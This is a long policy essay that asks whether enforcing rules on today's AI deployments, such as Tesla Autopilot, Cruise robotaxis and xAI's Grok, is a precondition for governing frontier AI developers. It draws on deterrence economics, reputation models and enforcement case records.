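# Whether regulating today's AI deployments is a precondition for governing frontier AI developers

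## What the claim says and what would make it true

Governments apply rules to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people already use, such as driver assistance, hiring software, face recognition and chatbots. Some have also begun to place separate duties on the few companies that train the most capable models. A recurring argument in AI policy is that a government that cannot enforce safety rules for the AI on its roads and in its offices has no hope of enforcing them against these companies. Critics reply that the hazards and the time available differ too much between the two tasks for a government's record on one to show much about the other.

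The precondition claim holds that governments cannot make frontier AI developers comply with safety obligations unless they first regulate present-day deployments effectively. A present-day deployment is an AI system already in use that is causing or has caused harm. One example is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates cars on public roads. Missy Cummings, a former adviser at the US road-safety agency, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a driver died in 2016 with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is also narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task. A frontier developer is a company, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A safety obligation is a duty to test, report, secure, restrict or withhold a system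 because of the harm it could do. For example, under California's SB 53 the biggest of these companies must each publish a safety framework, which explains how the company manages severe risks, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

The case for singling out frontier developers rests more on what their models could do than on harm already done. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. They suggest the amount of computation used in training as a first rough filter for identifying these models. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions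 they propose apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Such rules are ex ante, meaning they bind a company before it releases a system or before harm occurs, as a licence requirement does. Ex post rules apply afterwards, as when an agency fines a company over a crash.

### From a broken rule to changed conduct

Enforcing a rule is harder than writing one. A breach affects the company only after five steps, which together make up the enforcement chain.

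1. Detecting the breach. Companies often hold the only good records of what their systems did. After a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian in 2023, the company quickly showed regulators a video in which a human driver struck her first. It did not mention, according to a document on automated driving published by Newly Possible, that its own car had then dragged her about 20 feet.

2. Having authority over it. Some law has to reach both the conduct and the party responsible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of criminals who use AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. Under a regime that regulates only the uses of AI, the police could pursue every one of those cases without any consequence for the company whose model made them possible.

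3. Proving it. The regulator has to establish what happened, usually inside a technical system that the company understands far better. Cruise's video, taken alone, pointed to the human driver. Anderljung and colleagues list the powers that help here: demanding information, inspecting sites and requiring audits.

4. Imposing a penalty. This may be a fine, a public finding against the company or the loss of a licence. An agency with a proven case can still hold back, for want of money or of political support. Cruise did pay a criminal fine.

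5. Changing the conduct. A company can pay and carry on, or announce a repair that does not work. J.B. Branch, in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*, cites independent tests in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, still produced sexualised images after the company had announced new safeguards.

The probability that a breach leads to a penalty is the product of the rates at the first four steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency detects 50 per cent of breaches, has authority over 90 per cent of those, proves 60 per cent of the remainder and penalises 70 per cent of what it proves. The probability is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 19 per cent. The expected penalty is that probability multiplied by the size of the penalty, so a company would count a $100 million fine as about $19 million. If the rate at any step is zero, the expected penalty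 is also zero, however large the fine in the statute.

Knowing where a chain broke also helps in judging carry-over, the degree to which a regulator's record or capacity in one domain applies in another. "The government failed to regulate driver assistance" is therefore a poor premise unless it specifies how the government failed. An agency that failed to regulate hiring software because no statute covered the vendor may do well with a frontier developer once the legislature passes a law that covers it. An agency that failed because none of its staff could read the technical evidence will have the same weakness with frontier developers, at least until it hires people who can. Reluctance to confront rich, well-connected companies probably carries over most, since frontier developers are such companies.

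### Three readings

People who say that present enforcement has to come first may mean quite different things by it.

Taken literally, the claim is that governments cannot govern frontier AI developers unless they have first succeeded in regulating today's deployments. For that to be true, past enforcement would have to produce something that a government can get in no other way. One candidate is a regulator's reputation, meaning what companies believe about how likely it is to act, given its past conduct. Branch warns that if governments hesitate even over sexualised images of children, technology companies will conclude that "Enforcement will be negotiable." This mechanism is plausible, but it is better evidence that frontier governance would be harder without past success than that it would be impossible, because a regulator with a poor reputation can begin to repair it with its first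 serious case against a frontier developer.

The other candidate is regulatory capacity: the staff, expertise, legal powers, data and money a public body needs to enforce a rule. Capacity looks indispensable. Cummings expects very little progress on AI regulation until agencies employ people who understand the technology. Yet a government can acquire much of this capacity directly. In discussing the preconditions for rigorous enforcement, Anderljung and colleagues ask for technical standards, evaluation methods and expert staff. A legislature could fund all of these even if its regulators had never won a case against a carmaker.

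A single government with a bad record on regulating present-day deployments would refute the causal reading if it caught a frontier developer in breach, proved the breach and got the developer to change its conduct. That may be why few writers defend the claim in this strict form. Ramzanali and Lenhart come close when they object that lawmakers are adding frontier rules to a regulatory regime that does not exist, a shortfall they call "regulatory debt", but they allow that any one of these measures may be better than nothing.

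On a less demanding, evidential reading, weak enforcement now is a sign of weak enforcement later, whether or not one causes the other. Both may result from thin budgets or deference to large companies. When the Consumer Federation of America (2026) urged officials to investigate xAI over Grok's images, it asked, "If this does not lead to regulatory action, what will?" Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, draws the broader conclusion that if the US administration cannot scrutinise politically connected firms even when children are harmed, authority has already passed from public to private hands. Sexual images of children are an easy case for enforcement because they are illegal almost everywhere and the harm is obvious. A government that fails there can be expected to do worse in harder cases, where the law is new and the harm has not happened yet.

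Weak enforcement today is evidence that a government will fail to govern frontier developers only if it is more common among governments that later fail than among those that later succeed. The higher the ratio between the two rates, the stronger the evidence. If an observer initially thinks a government is equally likely to fail or succeed, and weak enforcement occurs in 80 per cent of governments that later fail and 40 per cent of those that later succeed, then observing it should shift the odds to two to one in favour of failure.

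The evidential reading would be weaker if governments that are lax about present-day deployments turned out to be no laxer than others with frontier developers. This is hard to measure because only a handful of governments have frontier developers within easy reach. The United States is already an awkward case for that reading. According to Branch, federal agencies kept using Grok through the scandal over its images. Yet Ramzanali and Lenhart report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, another frontier developer, to suspend access to its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, and enforced no standing safety obligation, so it is a poor model of frontier governance. Still, the case suggests that a government's readiness to confront AI companies varies a good deal with the hazard and perhaps with the company.

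The practical reading, which is more modest still, is that enforcing rules now builds what governments will need later. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) apply this to legislation in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, arguing that lawmakers can meet a new threat more easily by amending existing AI rules than by starting from nothing. They also point to tools that help with both present harms and later threats. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can expose toxic outputs today and also show how easily users can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains.

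The practical reading holds only if skills, tests and statutes developed for today's deployments also work for frontier AI. Investigators who learned on hiring software, for example, would have to be useful in a frontier case. It would count against the reading if a frontier regulator discarded most of what it inherited, or if a government built equal capacity by a shorter route. There are proposals for such a route. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that governments should avoid over-regulating in the short term while building the institutions they would need for far more advanced systems. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes how regulators could learn by working on frontier AI directly. They would begin by closely overseeing how developers meet broad principles, and move towards specific rules as their capacity grows. Even if the practical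 reading is correct, it gives a reason to enforce present rules but doesn't make enforcing them a precondition for governing frontier developers.

### Two claims that resemble it

Much of the public argument about present and future AI is about which harms matter more, rather than about this claim. In March 2023 an open letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. DAIR (2023), an AI research institute, published a reply by the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and addressed none of the existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power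 in a few hands.

That is a priority claim. It concerns where attention and regulation should go, and its truth does not depend on whether frontier rules would work, or on whether governments must enforce rules against present-day deployments first. Conversely, a person who thinks catastrophic risk from future models outweighs every present harm might accept the precondition claim in full, and push for strict enforcement against carmakers as a step towards controlling frontier developers. Some remarks fall between the two claims, such as Nathan Lambert's in Interconnects' *Tesla Autopilot's negligence and regulation*. He says that rules on who may train models of a certain size look absurd beside Autopilot and that regulators should start with the measures they have, but he does not assert that the later step would fail without the earlier one.

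The precondition claim is also easy to confuse with the view that governments should regulate both today's deployments and frontier developers. Tokson and colleagues hold that view, and the main advocates of frontier rules hold a similar one. Anderljung and colleagues write that the risks of current systems need urgent attention and that frontier regulation should complement that work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sectoral rules in areas such as housing and consumer protection, with each regulator keeping to what it does best. Neither layer depends on the other in this account. If the sectoral layer failed, a supporter of both would still pursue the frontier layer, while someone who held the precondition claim would expect the frontier layer to fail as well.

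### The reply from kind and timescale

Those who reject the precondition claim argue that frontier models differ in kind from other software and that there may not be time to regulate today's deployments first. Anderljung and colleagues name three problems that set frontier models apart from most other software: dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, during development or after release; users keep finding ways around safeguards; and a model can spread through open release, imitation or theft to people whom no regulator can reach. Nobody can recall a stolen model the way a road-safety agency can order the recall of a faulty car. On this view, success or failure in regulating cars predicts little about frontier developers. On timing, Winter and Bullock's essay *Radical Optionality* assumes a distinct possibility that AI will bring a transition at least as significant as the Industrial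 Revolution within years or decades. A government that meant to finish regulating hiring software first could easily be too late. The argument about differences in kind, if it holds, weakens the evidential reading of the precondition claim. The argument about timing is a reason not to wait, but it doesn't affect the causal reading. If prior success really is necessary, it remains necessary when time is short, and frontier governance will fail.

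Today's AI deployments are often called "narrow", which fits a driving system but not a chatbot. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their definition of frontier AI, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic compounds, because more targeted laws can deal with them. Grok, however, is a general-purpose system, and xAI, which trains it, is a frontier developer. At the peak in January 2026, people were using Grok thousands of times an hour to undress others in pictures without their consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). That same winter, as Branch notes, the US defence secretary announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

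In such a case, regulating the deployment and governing the frontier developer involve the same company and much the same model. An investigator who examines xAI over the images learns how the company tests its products and how candid it is with officials, and both would also matter in a dispute over, say, a model's knowledge of weapons. The two tasks still differ in the type of harm and in whether the law intervenes before or after it. An article in Just Security concludes from the Grok affair that regulators should govern capabilities at the level of the model, as frontier rules do, instead of pursuing individual outputs. A government's handling of Grok is therefore better evidence for or against the precondition claim than its handling of Autopilot. Cummings's view that driving systems and language models work on the same statistical principles would narrow that gap, but the similarity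 gives a car regulator no authority over OpenAI, and the regulator's engineers would still have to learn what a language model can do.

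## How past enforcement shapes what companies expect

A frontier developer deciding whether to follow a costly safety rule has to guess what the government will do if it breaks the rule. If the rule is new, there are no past cases under it, so the government's handling of carmakers, hiring-software vendors and chatbots may be the best guide available. The causal reading of the precondition claim holds only if companies draw conclusions about frontier enforcement from the government's record in those areas and change their behavior as a result.

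### What a breach costs the company

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. On his account a person commits an offence if it promises more than he could get by putting his time and resources to other uses. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it extends easily to companies. For a company that cares only about its average return, the choice comes down to one comparison. The company complies when

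p × F > G

The left-hand side is the expected penalty, where p is the probability of a penalty and F is its size. G is what the company gains by not complying.

A fine capped at $1 million would not deter a developer that could save $20 million by skipping a set of safety tests. Even if it were certain to be caught and fined, the developer would come out $19 million ahead. If the cap were instead 3 per cent of annual turnover, a developer with a turnover of $47 billion could be fined up to $1.41 billion. It would then comply if it put the chance of that fine above about 1.4 per cent (20 ÷ 1,410). California and New York cap fines in their frontier laws at dollar amounts, while the EU uses a share of turnover.

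In both cases, the regulator's record matters less than the precondition claim implies. Under the $1 million cap, the developer has no financial reason to comply, however strict it believes the regulator to be. Under the turnover cap, it would comply even if it expected the regulator to penalize only 2 in 100 breaches.

The example counts only the maximum fine. If the developer expects a tenth of that, the 1.4 per cent becomes 14 per cent. But a regulator may also be able to order a product off the market, as the US Commerce Department in effect did with Anthropic's newest models. If a model earns $50 million a week, a four-week withdrawal costs $200 million. Even with a fine of only $1 million, that would deter the developer once p passed about 10 per cent. Lawsuits and lost customers raise the cost of a breach further. The gain from a breach depends on the rule, since publishing a safety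 framework costs a developer little but holding back a finished model might cost it billions.

Becker drew an awkward conclusion from the same reasoning. Raising the probability of punishment, p, takes investigators, lawyers and courts, while a legislature can raise the penalty, F, just by changing the law. If offenders respond only to the product of the two, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. A government short of investigators might find this attractive, since it could write a very large fine into its frontier AI statute without strengthening its weak enforcement.

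That shortcut may not work. Becker cites early studies of felonies in which the likelihood of conviction generally had more effect on offenders than the severity of the sentence. Those studies do not show whether companies behave the same way, but if they do, doubling the fine would not make up for halving the chance of paying it. A company also has to act on its own estimate of p, because it cannot look up the true value. When a regulator almost never penalises anyone, companies have almost no penalties to learn from and may conclude that p is zero.

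### How companies judge a regulator

The standard theory of how such beliefs form comes from two papers that start from a puzzle posed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A chain store faces a series of potential rivals, one in each town. Each rival decides whether to enter. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which hurts the rival but also leaves the chain worse off than sharing would. Selten pointed out that fighting the first few rivals would not scare off the rest if they were perfectly informed, although intuitively it should. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the second-last town would deter nobody, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

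Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the puzzle by assuming that rivals cannot be sure whether the chain is weak, meaning that a price war costs it money, or strong, meaning that it prefers to fight. Rivals watch what the chain does and use Bayes' rule to revise their estimate of the probability that it is strong. A weak chain now has a reason to fight early, because each fight leaves rivals thinking it might be strong. If a rival would gain as much from an unopposed entry as it would lose in a price war, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong keeps rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain.

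The same model can describe enforcement, with a regulator in place of the chain and companies in place of the rivals. Breaking a rule corresponds to entering a market, and an enforcement case corresponds to a price war. A case may take more staff time and political goodwill than the recovery is worth, so an agency that looked only at the case in hand would often let the breach go. It has reason to bring the case if other companies are watching and will have their own chances to break the rule. This reasoning still applies when there are only a few frontier developers, because Kreps and Wilson get the same result whether one rival returns repeatedly or many rivals come once each.

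*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches similar results with a different model. In that model, the more often a player expects to use a reputation, the more valuable it is and the more the player will give up to get it. By the same logic, an agency that expects to lose its mandate next year has little reason to fight an expensive case now.

Milgrom and Roberts also calculate how soon rivals would stop challenging a chain that always fights. In their example, every rival has a fallback worth at least three quarters of what it would gain from an unopposed entry. If rivals initially think there is roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain always fights, a chain that does will face at most four challenges, however many towns there are. If they think the chance is one in a million, it will face at most nine. A regulator that companies expect to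 be weak could, in principle, change their minds within a handful of cases.

In these models, a visible failure to fight does far more harm than having no record. A single refusal shows that the chain is weak, and every later rival enters. Kreps and Wilson assume that rivals treat the refusal as proof, so no later fight can change their minds. If companies reasoned this way about regulators, and saw no difference between frontier rules and any others, one unpunished breach involving Autopilot or Grok would permanently destroy the credibility of frontier enforcement.

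This harsh result follows from the assumption that a strong chain always fights, so only a weak one ever holds back. Kreps and Wilson admit that they chose a model in which reputation is easily lost. Real agencies pass over cases for many reasons, including doubtful evidence and a shortage of staff, so a company would be rash to treat one such decision as proof that the agency is weak.

Companies may have reputations to protect too. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the chain and its rival are unsure about each other, and they can keep up a costly fight, each hoping the other will give in first. A developer that expects to deal with regulators in many countries for years might spend far more than a fine is worth to contest it, in order to discourage the next one. A small vendor that expects to meet the regulator only once has no such motive. A reputation built by fining small vendors may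 therefore be less effective against a frontier developer.

### How far a bad record carries over

Some invented figures illustrate a milder inference than the one in the chain-store models. A company thinks it equally likely that a regulator is tough or weak. A tough regulator acts on 80 per cent of breaches and a weak one on 20 per cent. The company then watches three breaches involving present-day deployments go unpunished. A tough regulator would let all three pass with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, and a weak one with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. By Bayes' rule the company's belief that the regulator is tough falls from 0.5 to

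(0.5 × 0.008) ÷ (0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.512) ≈ 0.015

Each unpunished breach cuts the odds that the regulator is tough to a quarter, and each punished one quadruples them. The belief would return to 0.5 only after three penalties in a row.

So far the belief is only about how the regulator treats present-day deployments. What the company expects under frontier rules depends on carry-over, the weight it gives to the possibility that frontier enforcement will be of the same type as the enforcement it has watched. If that weight is 0.9, and the company otherwise assumes a 0.5 chance of tough enforcement, its belief that frontier enforcement will be tough is 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.06. With a weight of 0.3, the belief is about 0.35. Two people who agree on every fact about a regulator's record can thus differ more than fivefold in how likely they think it is to be tough on frontier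 developers. Much of the dispute over the precondition claim is about this weight.

However, a company's belief about how tough a regulator is affects its conduct only through the penalty it expects. Expected penalties differ less than beliefs do, because in this example even a weak regulator acts on one breach in five. The table applies the same beliefs to the $1.41 billion fine, on the assumption that a regulator imposes the maximum whenever it acts.

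| Carry-over | Belief that frontier enforcement will be tough | Expected chance of a penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the company ignores the record) | 0.50 | 50% | $705 million |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 41% | $582 million |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 24% | $336 million |
| 1 (the record applies in full) | 0.015 | 21% | $295 million |

A developer that would save $20 million by breaking the rule complies in every row. One that would gain $500 million, perhaps by releasing a model months before finishing its safety tests, complies if carry-over is 0.3 but not if it is 0.9. With a fine of $1 million, neither would comply in any row. A bad enforcement record therefore reduces compliance when the gain from a breach is close to the expected penalty. That is more likely with a duty to delay or withhold a model than with a duty to publish a document, and duties to delay or withhold would matter most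 if a model were dangerous.

The 20 per cent figure is a high estimate for weak regulators. If a weak regulator never acted, complete carry-over would reduce the expected penalty to about $9 million, and even the developer with $20 million at stake would break the rule. With carry-over at 0.9, however, the expected penalty would still be about $64 million, because the fine is so large that even the small remaining chance of tough enforcement raises the expected penalty substantially.

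The calculation also counts every unpunished breach as evidence about toughness, which is wrong for any breach that no statute covered. And if a single decision, such as a budget cut, explains all three cases, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the company's belief should fall only to 0.2.

The chain-store models give little help in choosing the weight. Kreps and Wilson assume the chain has the same character in every town, which amounts to setting carry-over at 1. Milgrom and Roberts, more cautiously, expect past behaviour to be a guide in similar situations, and their advice on competition policy concerns markets that rivals might reasonably regard as similar. They also cite the economist F. M. Scherer's remark that very little was known about how far managers extrapolate from one market to another.

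Whether a developer would see any similarity between a recall of driving software and an order to withhold a language model probably depends on who makes the decisions. If the same attorney general or minister would make both, it seems reasonable for the developer to give past enforcement a lot of weight. If a legislature creates a new agency for frontier AI, with its own staff and legal powers, developers have less reason to expect it to act as the old one did. They may still expect that if the new agency's budget depends on the politicians who underfunded the old one.

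### Paper mills and workplaces

There is good evidence that companies learn from what happens to other companies. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills, using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the records include undetected and unpunished violations. Twenty-three authorities oversaw the mills, most of them state agencies and the rest regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency. The records contain 423 violations and only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

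Shimshack and Ward estimated the probability that a mill would exceed its limits in a given month. They included one term for whether the regulator had fined that mill in the past year, and another for whether it had fined any mill in the state. The statewide term captures the regulator's reputation. They adjusted for mill size, season, prices, lasting differences between states, and regulators' tendency to inspect mills they already suspect. For each fine, they then compared the violations the model predicted with those it would have predicted without the fine.

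On average, one additional fine cut the statewide probability of a violation by about 64 per cent in the following year and by about 27 per cent the year after. The fined mill responded only slightly more than its neighbours, and the difference was not statistically significant. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

Since $48,000 is not much money for a large mill, the mills were probably reacting less to the amount than to the news that the authority was willing to impose fines. The amount mattered only a little, since a fine 10 per cent larger went with about 1 per cent fewer violations. This matches what the reputation models predict, and it suggests that a regulator can build credibility with a few modest cases.

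The finding rests on few events, because only eight of the 23 authorities fined anyone for these pollutants. The fines were not assigned at random, and an authority that starts fining may be getting stricter in other ways at the same time. Mills might also have under-reported their discharges after seeing a neighbour punished, but Shimshack and Ward checked whether reported compliance after a fine changed when an inspector was present and found no sign that it did. A comparison without the statistical adjustments gives a similar result, with violation rates 62 per cent lower in years after a fine than in other years.

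More than half of the effect had faded by the second year. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to mills giving most weight to the regulator's recent actions when they think it may be changing. If reputations in AI enforcement fade as quickly, winning a case against a carmaker will do little to help a case against a frontier developer five years later, unless the regulator keeps winning in between. An old failure might also do little harm.

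The second study, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), examines how publicity about one employer's violations affects other employers. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, began issuing press releases about employers that had broken its rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), OSHA's policy required a release whenever a fine reached $40,000, and the agency sent the releases to local media and trade publications. Johnson compared cases just above and just below that threshold. These cases are likely to be much alike except that only those above it get a press release, so any difference in how other employers behave afterwards is probably due to the publicity.

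Johnson found that publicising one facility's violations led other facilities to improve their compliance substantially, and that their workers suffered fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. An earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017), calls this effect on other facilities general deterrence, as opposed to specific deterrence of the employer named in the release.

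Shimshack and Ward found that orders and notices achieved nothing. The OSHA releases may have succeeded because they reported substantial fines and reached people outside the industry. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers complied to avoid costly responses from their own workers. If so, the releases may have worked without changing anyone's opinion of OSHA, which makes them weaker evidence for regulator reputation than the paper-mill results. The effect would also depend on an audience that can hurt the company. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce it. A frontier regulator with no record could try the same method if a developer's staff or customers cared about what it published.

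Both studies measure spillover between firms under one regulator and one kind of rule. A mill that hears of a neighbour's fine for excess discharge learns how the agency that issues its own permit treats pollutants it also discharges. Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills respond only to enforcement in their own jurisdiction. They also left out fines for paperwork errors, reporting errors and poor maintenance, so their results cannot show whether a penalty for one kind of breach discourages another kind. Johnson's results likewise concern a single agency and its rules on workplace safety. Neither study tests whether deterrence carries over between hazards or between agencies, as it must under the causal reading if an enforcement record on hiring software is to affect a frontier developer's conduct.

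A direct test would measure whether a penalty in one field changes compliance in another, using companies that answer to two agencies or to one agency for two hazards. For example, a large technology company fined by a privacy regulator might start reporting safety incidents to a different agency more promptly. If such companies did so consistently, a weight nearer 0.9 than 0.3 would be plausible. If nothing changed, a government could neglect hiring software without losing much credibility with frontier developers, though the neglect could still harm job applicants.

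## Driver assistance and robotaxis

AI that steers cars has been in everyday use on American roads for about a decade, so it has the longest safety record of any widely deployed AI system. The record covers two kinds of product. Driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD), steer and brake while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Robotaxis, such as those of Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

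### Who can take a car off the road

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and can sell it without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which Cummings advised, can check the claim afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's paperwork the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The audit covers, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some of the standards did not apply to the car.

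NHTSA also investigates defects. It starts with a preliminary evaluation and may proceed to an engineering analysis, which usually comes before a recall. In a recall, the company has to repair the affected vehicles, often through an over-the-air update if the problem is in software. If the agency doubts that the repair worked, it can open a recall query. The cars normally stay on the road during this process, and NHTSA has to show that they are defective.

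Some states also require permits for cars without a driver. In California, a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, before offering a commercial service, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits and can suspend or restrict them. Tesla needs no such permit to sell Autopilot or FSD to private owners, because the law treats the human behind the wheel as the driver.

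### Autopilot along the enforcement chain

The driver, Joshua Brown, died in 2016, a few weeks after Cummings had urged a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles. She writes in IEEE Spectrum that neither her plea nor Brown's death led the government to act. In 2021 NHTSA issued a standing order requiring companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, and began investigating Autopilot.

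The order helped NHTSA detect crashes. Of the 956 crashes it reviewed in which Autopilot was initially said to have been in use, 510 came from reports under the order. But NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how much the agency depended on what Tesla knew. Tesla's cars mostly send crash data to the company when an airbag or a similar device has fired, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data system had missed.

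NHTSA still built a convincing case. It excluded 377 of the crashes because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or was irrelevant. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Most drivers whose reactions it could check braked in the last second before impact or not at all. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with loose limits on how they could use Autopilot.

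On 12 December 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update that mainly added warnings. Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on vehicle automation for decades, thinks the recall was far too weak. He points out in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that Ford and General Motors use infrared cameras to check where drivers are looking, and that Tesla could have confined Autopilot to the freeways it was designed for. Aside from lawsuits and bad publicity, the recall probably cost Tesla little more than what it spent writing the update.

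By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, had received the fix, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is much less clear whether drivers paid more attention as a result. In April 2024 the agency opened a recall query, citing 20 crashes in cars that already had the fix (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. In tests with the car's camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

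Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little, since gaps in Tesla's data prevent anyone from calculating a reliable crash rate. The camera test is more worrying because it does not depend on crash counts. The query still appears to be open in late 2026, so the public does not know whether the last step, a change in Tesla's conduct, has happened.

### Later inquiries and the Benavides verdict

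In October 2024, NHTSA began examining whether Tesla's FSD detects when its cameras cannot see properly and warns the driver in time, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it knew of nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers 3,203,754 cars and that the agency suspects Tesla of under-reporting such crashes. NHTSA was still asking Tesla for data on 2 July 2026, in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

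A second investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while using FSD. It covers 2.9 million cars, and by December the agency had 62 reports. NHTSA then gave Tesla five more weeks to answer its questions (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). In October 2026, the agency took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). None of these cases had led to a recall by the time of those documents.

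Outsiders can check very little of this. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further fatal crashes in the federal records that November, but Tesla's filings are heavily redacted. According to *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* (2026), an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, Tesla is the only major robotaxi operator that fully redacts its crash narratives. The same article reports 15 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles of Tesla's paid robotaxi service, about four times the rate that Tesla gives for minor collisions by human drivers. That comparison is at most suggestive, because there are so few crashes and no narratives to show who was at fault.

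A jury treated Tesla more harshly than the regulators did. In 2019 George McGee, driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, went through a stop sign at about sixty miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. On 1 August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

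The trial judge let the $243 million verdict stand in February 2026, but Tesla appealed, so the penalty remains uncertain seven years after the crash. That November, the company was still arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce back Tesla, claiming that the award could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such awards push companies to build safer products.

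In 2022, Mercedes-Benz executives said the company would accept legal responsibility while its Drive Pilot system was in control. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, concluded in 2023, as Changing Lanes recounts, that Mercedes had accepted only the liability for defective products that the law already imposed on it. It had not accepted liability for negligent driving, which would matter most after a fatal crash. Koopman called this a "moral crumple zone" strategy, using the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for arrangements in which the human takes the blame for a machine's failure. Tesla's manual similarly makes the driver responsible for the car at all times, and the Benavides jury accepted only part of that argument.

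### Cruise, Waymo and the power to withhold a permit

On 2 October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged an injured pedestrian. Within weeks, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits because, as Shladover explains, the company had not reported the event fully and promptly. Other penalties were small by comparison. Changing Lanes puts the settlement with the victim at $8 million to $12 million and a fine from another state regulator at $112,500. General Motors, which had already lost more than $10 billion on Cruise, eventually closed the robotaxi business.

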